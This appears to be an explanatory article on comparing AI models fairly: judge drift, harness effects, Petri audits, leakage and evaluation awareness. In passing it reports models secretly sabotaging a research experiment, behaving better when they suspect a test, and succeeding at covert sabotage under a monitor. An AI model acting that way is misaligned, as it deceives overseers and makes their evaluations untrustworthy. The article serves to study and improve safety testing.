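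If regrading everything is too expensive, the evaluator can use an *anchor set*, a fixed sample of responses with human labels that each new judge grades. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest change took about 100. Adjusting the judges' scores with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment can remove. The adjustment corrected each judge's overall strictness, but not its differences from human scores on particular essays.

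Zhang and Yang propose auditing a new judge with about 200 calls on an anchor set. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it reorders the responses more than a repeat run of the old judge does, the evaluator should regrade everything. If all the scores have only moved up or down, an adjustment is enough. The audit gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of hosted models, but Zhang and Yang set its thresholds after seeing some of their data, so it needs more testing.

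Pass/fail verdicts are harder to adjust when the judge changes. A stricter judge turns borderline passes into fails, but the old verdicts don't show which passes were borderline. The evaluator can use the new judge's error rates to correct the overall pass rate, but has to regrade the responses to get the individual verdicts.

An anchor set can also mislead if it doesn't resemble the suite. Zhang and Yang chose many of their anchors for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchor set, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. For A and B, the anchors should include ordinary responses from both models in all four categories.

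An evaluator can keep using an open-weight judge after its developer retires it, because the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights. The evaluator also needs suitable hardware and a frozen copy of the software that runs the judge. An open-weight judge may be less accurate than a hosted one. On 322 database queries, ROSE's agreement with expert labels was a kappa of 0.81 with o3 as the judge and 0.65 with the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Newer open models may have narrowed that gap, so the evaluator should test current ones on the calibration set before choosing a hosted judge.

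Finally, every published score should include the judge's version. Pei and colleagues label their scores "o3-2504", for the o3 model released in April 2025, and keep old scores under the old label when the judge changes. Labels are easy to add and keep readers from mixing scores from different judges, but they don't make those scores comparable. Pei and colleagues also promise to replace the judge only with one that does better on all four of their accuracy measures. They may have to replace it when o3 is shut down, even if no candidate meets that standard.

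### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

When a hosted product is evaluated continuously, a falling score can mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by mixing human-labeled anchor items into the stream of new responses. The anchors stay the same when the product changes, so a shift in their scores means the judge has changed.

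Each time the judge rescores an anchor, the method calculates

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

with both scores between 0 and 1. It then compares g with q, the average value of g when monitoring began. To detect a stricter judge, it keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ sets how strongly the total reacts, and the method chooses it using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second total with the opposite sign detects a more lenient judge, so with one rubric the combined chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If q is 0.5, λ is 1 and a stricter judge lowers g to 0.4 on every anchor, the total grows by 10% per anchor and passes 40 after 39 anchors.

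A separate monitor tracks the scores of new responses. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of further items, called the *guard window*. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the window ends, the method attributes the drop in scores to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the drop to the product. The anchors need frequent checks because a changed judge can trigger the alarm for new responses before the alarm for the anchors.

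Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised scores by only about 0.03 to 0.07, but the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 items, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

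If the product and the judge both change within the guard window, the method attributes the difference to the judge alone, so the evaluator has to check the product again afterwards.

With a frozen suite, regrading stored responses is a simpler way to tell whether a score changed because of the model's responses or the judge. Suppose the evaluator reruns A after six months and its pass rate has fallen from 80% to 74%. The current judge then regrades A's original responses. If their pass rate is still 80%, the drop comes from A's new responses, and if it is 74%, the drop comes from the judge. If it is 77%, each accounts for about half, though a three-point change could be regrading noise if the judge changes as many verdicts as the one in the EPAM testbed.

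## Do all the models sit the same test?

Models A and B answered the same 200 scenarios, and the same judge graded their responses. The comparison can still be unfair if the models answered under different conditions. The scenario is only part of a model's input. The rest depends on the company that hosts the model and on the *harness* (or scaffold), the software that passes messages and tool results to the model and controls how much of the earlier conversation is included.

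### Conditions that can differ

| Condition | How it can differ between A and B |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) | A provider's app may add instructions that its developer API leaves out |
| Sampling settings | The providers' default temperatures may differ |
| Reasoning effort | "High" may buy more computation from one provider than from another |
| Tool format | One model may know the format from training, while the other has never seen it |
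| Token limits | A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it answers |
| Hosting provider | Hosts of the same open-weight model may use different software or compress the weights |
| Safety filters | A separate filter may block a request before the model sees it |

The same setting can affect two models differently. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast models as research assistants at an AI company and asked them to help with safety research. With reasoning switched on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about as often as it did without reasoning. Switching reasoning on for both models therefore changes the gap between them.

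Providers also differ in how much of a model's reasoning they reveal. Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. They searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested and found none from GPT-5, but they also had less of its text to search.

Problems with tool calls can make a model look safer than it is. For the first release of Petri, Anthropic accessed GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. Both models frequently got the tool-calling syntax wrong, and the errors may have come from the models themselves or from how a host handled their calls. In the A and B suite, a model whose refund calls all fail would pass a criterion that checks only for unapproved refunds, because it never issues any refunds.

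### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which uses no judge, shows how much the harness can matter. An agent plays turn-based games whose rules and goal it has to work out for itself, and software scores it by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results of running one model with two harnesses in September 2026.

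The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so it fits within the model's limit.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
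|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences between the adapter scores mean little.

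OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

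Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

The Decoder's earlier *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the models were tested under different conditions and on different scenarios. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5's came from a semi-private set with the official harness.

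### Identical settings or each provider's recommended ones?

When two models run under the same settings and are scored by the same judge, a gap between their scores is easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize makes this argument for its Standard harness and adds that a future general AI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. Using the same settings for every model also stops each provider from choosing the ones that give its own model the highest score.

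OpenAI argues for testing its models with recommended settings because they match how people use the models. It trains them to keep their reasoning during a conversation and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

Identical settings can also unintentionally favour one provider. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the official harness used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. Some settings can't be the same for every model. Petri can *prefill* a reply, writing its opening words for the target to continue, but many frontier models no longer allow this, so Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* leaves it off by default.

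François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that every API customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that using different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

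Someone choosing between A and B for a product should test each model as they would deploy it. Both should get the company's system prompt and the same tools, but each should use its provider's own tool-calling format and recommended way of handling reasoning. A common limit on cost or waiting time per task also makes sense, since customers will notice both. Identical settings are better for a researcher studying how models perform with one interface.

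If the budget allows, the evaluator can run the 50 agent tasks both ways. A and B each passed 35. If B passes 42 with its provider's recommended settings while A still passes 35, the tie was at least partly due to the harness.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Neither claimed that the results ranked the models precisely, and the test conditions show why.

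*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which used an automated auditor to produce long simulated conversations and ran the Claude models without extended thinking. OpenAI (2025) ran the same two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning on by default. The two reports' results for Opus 4 therefore come from different configurations. On OpenAI's tests for scheming, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, so reasoning doesn't always make a model safer.

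Anthropic's auditor tests used a scaffold built for Claude, which put tool calls in the conversation text, marked with special tags, instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, a model wrote that it was using a tool but ended its turn without producing the call. Bowman and colleagues think this complicates the tool-heavy tests of deception and self-preservation but makes little difference to the results on flattery and misuse. That seems reasonable, since giving harmful advice usually requires no tool.

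Another test measured whether a model could complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one as another model monitored it. The test used each provider's own tool mechanism but didn't preserve hidden reasoning between turns, which could put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. The Claude models succeeded at the sabotage more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how well the models could work with that setup. To account for this, they also compared each model's success on the harmful task with its success on the ordinary one. They left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the API their tools best supported.

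OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem, because it had developed some of them against its own models. For one test, human testers had found conversations that got particular OpenAI models to break their system instructions, and OpenAI replayed the user messages to other models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, but the testers had never searched for Claude's weaknesses, so the test was probably easier for Claude. OpenAI warns that the comparison isn't strictly like for like. OpenAI also left out tests that use developer messages, because the two companies structure these differently.

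Both companies tested models through the developer API and relaxed some of the usual safety filters. Anthropic warns that many of its findings won't carry over to ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and filters. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged it, but ChatGPT's filters might block the same exchanges. The person choosing between A and B will build on an API, so API results are the right ones to use, provided the tests use the same filters as the finished assistant.

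### Petri gives each target a different conversation

In the A and B suite, both models receive the same words. Petri freezes only a *seed instruction*, a short brief from which the auditor improvises the conversation. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support irrational or destructive plans.

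The auditor first writes the target's system prompt, declares any tools the target can use and sends an opening message. In this case, the user might say that they have been awake for two days and want to empty their savings tonight and drive to Nevada. After each reply, the auditor writes another user message or makes up the result of a tool call, since no real tools run. The conversation continues until the auditor ends it or it reaches the turn limit, currently 30 by default. A judge then scores the transcript.

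If A urges the user to talk to someone they trust and B starts planning the route, the auditor's next messages to A and B will differ. The system prompts and opening messages may also differ, because the auditor writes new ones for each run. Adapting to the model's replies is useful because real users do the same, and a fixed script can stop making sense after an unexpected reply. But if B scores worse than A, the reason may be that the auditor put B under more pressure.

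Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) used 181 seed scenarios. Each target model went through every seed twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Some secondary accounts mistakenly give 362 as the number of seeds.

The targets used their default sampling settings. Anthropic switched thinking off for its own models and OpenAI's to bring out a wider range of behaviour. This makes sense when searching for problems, but the results are less informative for customers who will use those models with thinking on. Anthropic doesn't mention doing the same for Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, so some targets may have reasoned before answering while others didn't.

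### How much does the auditor matter?

For the first release of Petri, Anthropic used five models as auditors and found clear differences between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. GPT-5 seemed better than the others at auditing Claude Sonnet models. With an earlier version of the auditor's prompt, o4-mini drew out much more misaligned behaviour than the others, so an auditor's effectiveness also depends on its instructions.

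Auditors can also change what a scenario tests. In Anthropic's whistleblowing experiments, the target was supposed to be an autonomous system that decided whether to report wrongdoing. The auditor sometimes cast it instead as an assistant that raised its concern and waited for instructions, then asked it whether any authorities should know. Those conversations tested whether the target would act on a hint, while others from the same seed could test whether it would act independently.

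Souly and colleagues found that auditor pressure can affect two targets in opposite ways. Their auditor's instructions included a line about getting the target to sabotage its task. With this line, the auditor sometimes made ordinary tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's maths into one to make it solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Removing the line and related wording in the task descriptions reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals but slightly increased Opus 4.5 Preview's.

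The auditor needs the same controls as the judge. The evaluator should pin each auditor's model version and prompt, use the same auditors for every target model, and report results separately for each auditor. If model A does better than model B with one auditor and worse with another, an average would hide that the ranking depends on the auditor.

The evaluator can also leave less for the auditor to invent. Souly and colleagues gave the target a detailed system prompt and predefined tools modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Running each seed several times would average out some of the remaining variation between conversations, but it would not correct for an auditor that is consistently more effective against one family of models.

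Anthropic says that Petri is not primarily a benchmark, and that its scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values. Large score differences across many seeds and several auditors are reasonable evidence that the models differ. A small difference, or one that appears with only one auditor, could easily come from differences in the conversations.

### How to count rolled-back conversations

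Petri's auditor can also *roll back* a conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. The abandoned branch stays in the auditor's context but not in the target's. In the manic-episode example, if the target urges caution, the auditor can go back and request help with a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings.

One scenario can therefore have several outcomes. Souly and colleagues count them in three ways: by the last branch only, by whether the behaviour occurred on any branch, and by the share of branches where it occurred. Suppose model A declines a harmful request on two branches and gives in on the third, while model B gives in on its first and only branch. Each model has one failure under the first two methods, but under the third, A's failure rate is one in three and B's is one in one.

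The last branch is a poor measure of any behaviour that makes the auditor roll back. If a target remarks that it may be in a test, the auditor may roll back and retry until the remark disappears. Souly and colleagues found fewer such remarks on last branches for this reason. The last-branch figure therefore partly measures how well the auditor avoids prompting these remarks.

Counting a failure on any branch has a different problem, because each extra branch gives the target another chance to fail. If each branch independently has a 10% chance of failure, a target with five branches fails 41% of the time. Auditors often roll back when the target refuses, so the most cautious model may end up with the most branches.

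In current versions of Petri, the judge reads every branch and gives the whole transcript one set of scores, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*. This doesn't exactly match any of the three counts. Version 3.0.9 changed how the judge handles branches, according to Meridian Labs' release notes for Petri, so the evaluator should record the software version. The evaluator can give every target the same number of attempts by switching rollback off or using a fixed number of branches.

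### What to do with blocked, failed and timed-out runs

Some runs end without a usable response because a server times out, a filter blocks the request, or the auditor fails to set up the scenario. Providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which could leave the rest of a safety suite unfinished. How the evaluator handles these runs can change the ranking.

Suppose 15 of B's 50 failures were agent tasks that timed out. If timeouts count as failures, B has 150 passes out of 200, or 75%, and A is ahead with 80%. If the evaluator drops the 15 runs, B has 150 out of 185, or 81%, which puts it ahead of A with the same answers.

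Dropping the same 15 scenarios for both models is fairer, because both then take the same test. But the result depends on how A did on those scenarios. If A passed 12 of them, its score is 148 out of 185, or 80%, and it is still behind B. If it passed only 5, its score is 155 out of 185, or 84%, and it is ahead. The dropped scenarios may also be the hardest or longest ones, in which case the remaining 185 are less representative of the work the evaluator wanted to test.

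The right rule depends on why the run failed. If the host had an outage, the evaluator should retry. If B ran out of time or tokens because it works slowly, it makes sense to count a failure, since customers would have the same problem. If the evaluator is comparing finished products, a filter's block can count as a pass for a harmful request and a failure for a harmless one. If the evaluator is comparing the models themselves, a block doesn't show how the model would have answered.

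ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks the remaining tasks as incorrect when a model can't produce a full set of outputs. If timeouts and retries prevent a run from finishing at one reasoning level, ARC Prize may leave out that whole level, and it promises to explain the omission. The first rule can penalise a model for an unreliable API, and the second could hide a level at which the model is too slow to use. Publishing the rules at least lets readers see which has happened.

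For Petri, Meridian Labs advises evaluators to check the audit-quality scores first, then drop or rerun failed audits. One score flags auditors that didn't create a coherent scenario, and another flags conversations stuck in a loop. This is sensible, but the target can help cause a loop. If B causes more loops than A, dropping those conversations removes some of B's bad behaviour from the results. It is safer to rerun a flagged seed for both targets, with the same limit on attempts.

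The evaluator should write these rules before seeing any scores, because afterwards it's tempting to find a technical excuse for a favourite model's failures. Retries should depend on the type of error and never on the verdict, since rerunning only the failed responses gives a model extra chances to pass. Running the scenarios in random order also helps, because an interruption then won't remove most of one category.

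If some runs are still missing, the evaluator can report the range of possible results. With 15 outcomes unknown, B's pass rate could be anywhere from 75%, if all 15 would have failed, to 82.5%, if all would have passed. A's 80% lies inside that range, so the missing runs alone would make it unclear which model did better.

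## Does a frozen suite stay valid as models change?

If the evaluator keeps using the same 200 scenarios for two years, a pass rate of 90% at the end may not mean what it meant at the start. New models may have seen the scenarios in training, may find most of them easy, or may recognise them as a test. Developers may have adjusted their models to do well on them. Some scenarios may have had faults from the beginning, and these faults matter more as the models improve.

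### Leakage into training data

*Leakage*, or contamination, happens when scenarios or their answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can pass from memory. Public scenarios are most at risk, but private ones can leak too, because testing a model through an API sends them to its provider.

One way to detect leakage is to check whether a model can recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from public software projects. GPT-5 received each problem's description, original human-written fix and tests, then had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce details from memory. One judge labelled how much new detail each reply contained, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

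All three models in the check had seen some of the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix from its ID alone. These examples show that leakage happened, but they don't measure how much it raised each model's score.

A simpler test hides part of each question and asks the model to fill it in. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LLMEval-Fair* on 1,000 questions from each of several sources, with three attempts per question. The table shows the number of successful completions on two public sets of Chinese exam questions and on the researchers' private question bank.

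| Model | C-Eval (public) | AGIEval, Chinese part (public) | Private bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 224 | 248 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 153 | 80 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 117 | 105 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 77 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 86 | 48 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 74 | 75 |

A model can sometimes guess the missing text, so the private bank serves as a baseline. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most public questions, but it completed by far the most private ones too. Its excess on C-Eval over the private bank is 45, compared with 56 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for GPT-4o, while o3-mini did worse on C-Eval than on the private bank. The excess is only a rough measure of leakage, because some sets may be easier to guess than others.

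Leakage can help one provider more than another because providers collect and filter their training data differently and at different times. If model A's training data ends before the suite appears online and model B's ends afterwards, only B can have memorised it. If B then passes ten scenarios from memory that it would otherwise have failed, this cancels a ten-scenario lead for A.

Zhang and colleagues argue that leakage distorted C-Eval's ranking, which placed Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao 1.5 Pro two places higher than the private bank did. They cite these models' high completion counts as evidence. But the comparison covers only six models, and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit the explanation because C-Eval ranked it two places lower than the private bank did, even though it completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao.

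Training on descriptions of behavioural tests may raise a model's score, even though the scenarios often have no single answer to memorise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning that they were being tested. Publishing a description of a suite could therefore affect later scores even if the scenarios stay secret.

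Evaluators who publish scenarios can put them behind a password or add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the file from training. A canary string works only if every developer filters for it.

### Saturation

A category is *saturated* when the models being compared pass nearly everything in it. Model A passed all 50 harmful requests, so that category can't show whether A's successor is better. The category is still worth keeping because it can show whether the successor is worse, and it separates A from B.

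A benchmark can saturate quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of coding tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Scores can also level off below 100%. Six of the 17 models in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored between 90 and 94 out of 100. The researchers see this as a limit of current model architectures, but errors in the answer keys or by the judge could produce the same plateau. The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.95, so even a perfect model would score about 95%.

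### Faulty scenarios

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slow improvement was due to the models or the problems, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, usually tests that rejected correct solutions.

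In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others. Another 5.1% had other faults.

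The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve any of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

But a model can pass a faulty problem if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that wasn't clearly specified in the description. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it. Faulty tests can therefore make leakage worse, because they pass a model that has memorized the expected solution and fail one that works out a different correct solution.

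Pass criteria for a judge can have the same faults. Suppose the system prompt in a refund scenario requires a manager's approval, but the pass criterion requires an email to the manager. If A asks for approval through the company's chat tool instead, it fails even though it followed the rule.

Reviewing the scenarios before freezing them helps, but it can miss many flaws. SWE-bench Verified came from a clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and 500 remained. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

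The SWE-Bench Pro audit also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in 4.1%. The earlier audit was less likely to find such tests because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

The person comparing A and B should therefore check scenarios that both models passed as well as those that both failed. If they look for mistakes only in the scenarios A failed, corrections can raise A's score but can't lower it. The reviewers shouldn't know which model each correction would help.

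### Tuning against the same suite and judge

A developer can fit a model to a suite without training on it by running the suite after every change and keeping the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will be real improvements, and others will have raised the score by chance.

Suppose B's developer tries 20 equally good system prompts. Each prompt's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of four passes, about what the least repeatable judge described earlier would cause on its own. The best of the 20 totals will be seven or eight passes above the average, which is most of A's lead.

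A developer who tunes against a known judge can also produce answers that score higher with that judge without being any better. Evaluators can partly protect against both problems by holding back some scenarios and a second judge for a final test that developers can't repeat.

Scenario writers can also tune a suite by revising its scenarios until particular models fail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) refined a sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they haven't found a version that makes it fail. A model released after the suite was frozen has the same advantage, because nobody revised the scenarios to make it fail.

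### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an agent task, a model might suspect a test because the customer database has only three entries. If it then follows the refund rule because of that suspicion, its pass is weak evidence of what it would do with real customers.

Newer models mention being tested more often than older ones, at least in some families. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. If awareness of being tested makes models behave better, scores on a frozen suite can rise from one generation to the next without any change in how the models behave in ordinary use.

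The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour comes from experiments that change that awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased.

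Other experiments have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that voicing awareness of being tested raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on the safety benchmark FORTRESS. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a request when they take it for a test of their capabilities. If the request is harmful, complying would count as a failure.

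Evaluators have no single awareness score they could use to correct a pass rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures of awareness was statistically significant, so a model that ranks high on one measure may rank low on another.

### Petri's attempt to make tests more realistic

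For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the auditor's seed instructions to try to reduce models' awareness of being tested. It added background and specific names and places, and removed wording that made it obvious that nobody was watching. It also moved the opportunity to misbehave to a later, less conspicuous point in the conversation.

Anthropic also added a *realism classifier*, a prompted model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. If an action seems implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to be rewritten. The classifier is meant to catch avoidable clues that the scenario is artificial, such as inconsistent tool results, without removing features the scenario needs. For example, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give the model that authority, even if it looks suspicious.

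Anthropic tested the changes separately and together on ten target models. On the Claude models, spoken awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. It also fell for most of the other targets, but the effect was clearest for recent Claude models.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, especially with both changes in place. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the planted opportunities had become so inconspicuous that some models missed or ignored them.

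In these cases, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. Suppose the evaluator hides an improper refund request deep in a long email thread. A finds and approves it, while B passes only because it never reads that far. The evaluator can count such runs separately by checking the stored tool calls to see whether the target opened the email.

### When awareness differs between providers

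Awareness can distort the comparison between A and B when one model recognises more of the scenarios than the other. If it raised every model's pass rate by the same amount, the gap would stay the same.

A and B each passed 35 of the 50 agent tasks. Suppose A recognised ten of them as tests and passed all ten because of it. It then passed 25 of the other 40, or 62.5%. If B recognised none, its 70% is a fair estimate of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. B would then be better by 7.5 points in use, although the suite shows a tie. (This assumes that the ten tasks were about as difficult as the others.)

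Models from different providers differ in how often they say they are being tested, but their ranking depends on the scenario. In Petri 2.0's results, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested much less often than recent Claude models. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, while models from other providers did so in at most two. So an evaluator can't use awareness rates from one suite to adjust the results of another.

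Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that suspecting a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In the scenario, each model played a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in four of the other eight.

### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having a judge search the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. This misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two versions of Claude Opus.

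| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 seems much less aware of being tested than its predecessor if we judge by its spontaneous remarks, but it was far better at identifying tests when asked. Asking is also imperfect, because the question may make the model consider a possibility it hadn't considered during the task. Donnelly and colleagues also tried three families of methods for detecting unspoken awareness from a model's internal activity, and none was reliable.

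Discarding only the runs in which a model mentions a test is therefore risky. In the example above, removing A's ten recognised tasks would reveal its 62.5% pass rate on the rest. But if B recognised just as many tasks without saying so, it would keep its ten easy passes while A lost its own, and the comparison would penalise A merely for mentioning the test.

Anthropic tuned Petri 2.0's changes to reduce spoken awareness of being tested. It expects them to reduce unspoken awareness too, but says it has no concrete evidence of how much. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. It also found that removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

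### Testing with the real system prompt and scaffold

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs. Anthropic says that a new add-on, Dish, makes tests far more realistic by using a model's real system prompt and scaffold instead of ones written by the auditor.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains how this works with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The agent runs in an isolated environment with its usual system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor can edit the background information that the agent's software adds to the conversation, such as details of the working folder. As in standard Petri, the auditor also writes the user's messages and makes up tool results, although simple planning tools run normally. An implausible tool result can therefore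 still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Meridian Labs recommends standard Petri for broad comparisons of models and Dish for assessing coding agents as people use them. This makes sense, because testing Claude in Claude Code and an OpenAI model in Codex compares two products, each with its own prompt and tools. A and B would both run inside the same assistant, so comparing them avoids this problem.

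### Changing the suite without losing the old scores

When an evaluator finds a faulty, leaked or unrealistic scenario, keeping it makes the scores less valid, but repairing it means new scores can't be compared with old ones. Petri 2.0 revised its existing seeds and added 70 new ones, so a difference between a model's scores on the first two versions could come from either the model or the seeds.

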